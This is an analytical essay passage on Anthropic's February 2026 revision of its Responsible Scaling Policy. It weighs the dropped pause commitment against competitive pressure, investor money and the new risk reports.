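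### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its main public commitment to put safety before growth. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a much weaker one.

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It plans to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, the first of which appeared that month.

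Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors rushed ahead. Gan's analysis of racing labs partly supports him, since one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a rule for every lab. But every lab can make the same argument, and the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did.

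Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round in the same month. No public evidence, including the timing, shows that investors asked for the change. They didn't need to, because the company's managers knew as well as its investors did that an indefinite pause would be extremely expensive for a company that had just raised so much money.

Anthropic still showed some restraint after the revision, limiting the release of Mythos that spring. The new reports have also given outsiders like METR something specific to check. But Anthropic can now disclose a danger to the public without having to stop, so it gave up a firm limit in exchange for greater openness.

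Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's goals. Such a law would solve the problem Kaplan described, because a lab could keep an expensive promise without giving its rivals an advantage. Until one exists, Anthropic's investors rely on managers who have already changed their most important safety promise once because competitors hadn't made the same one.
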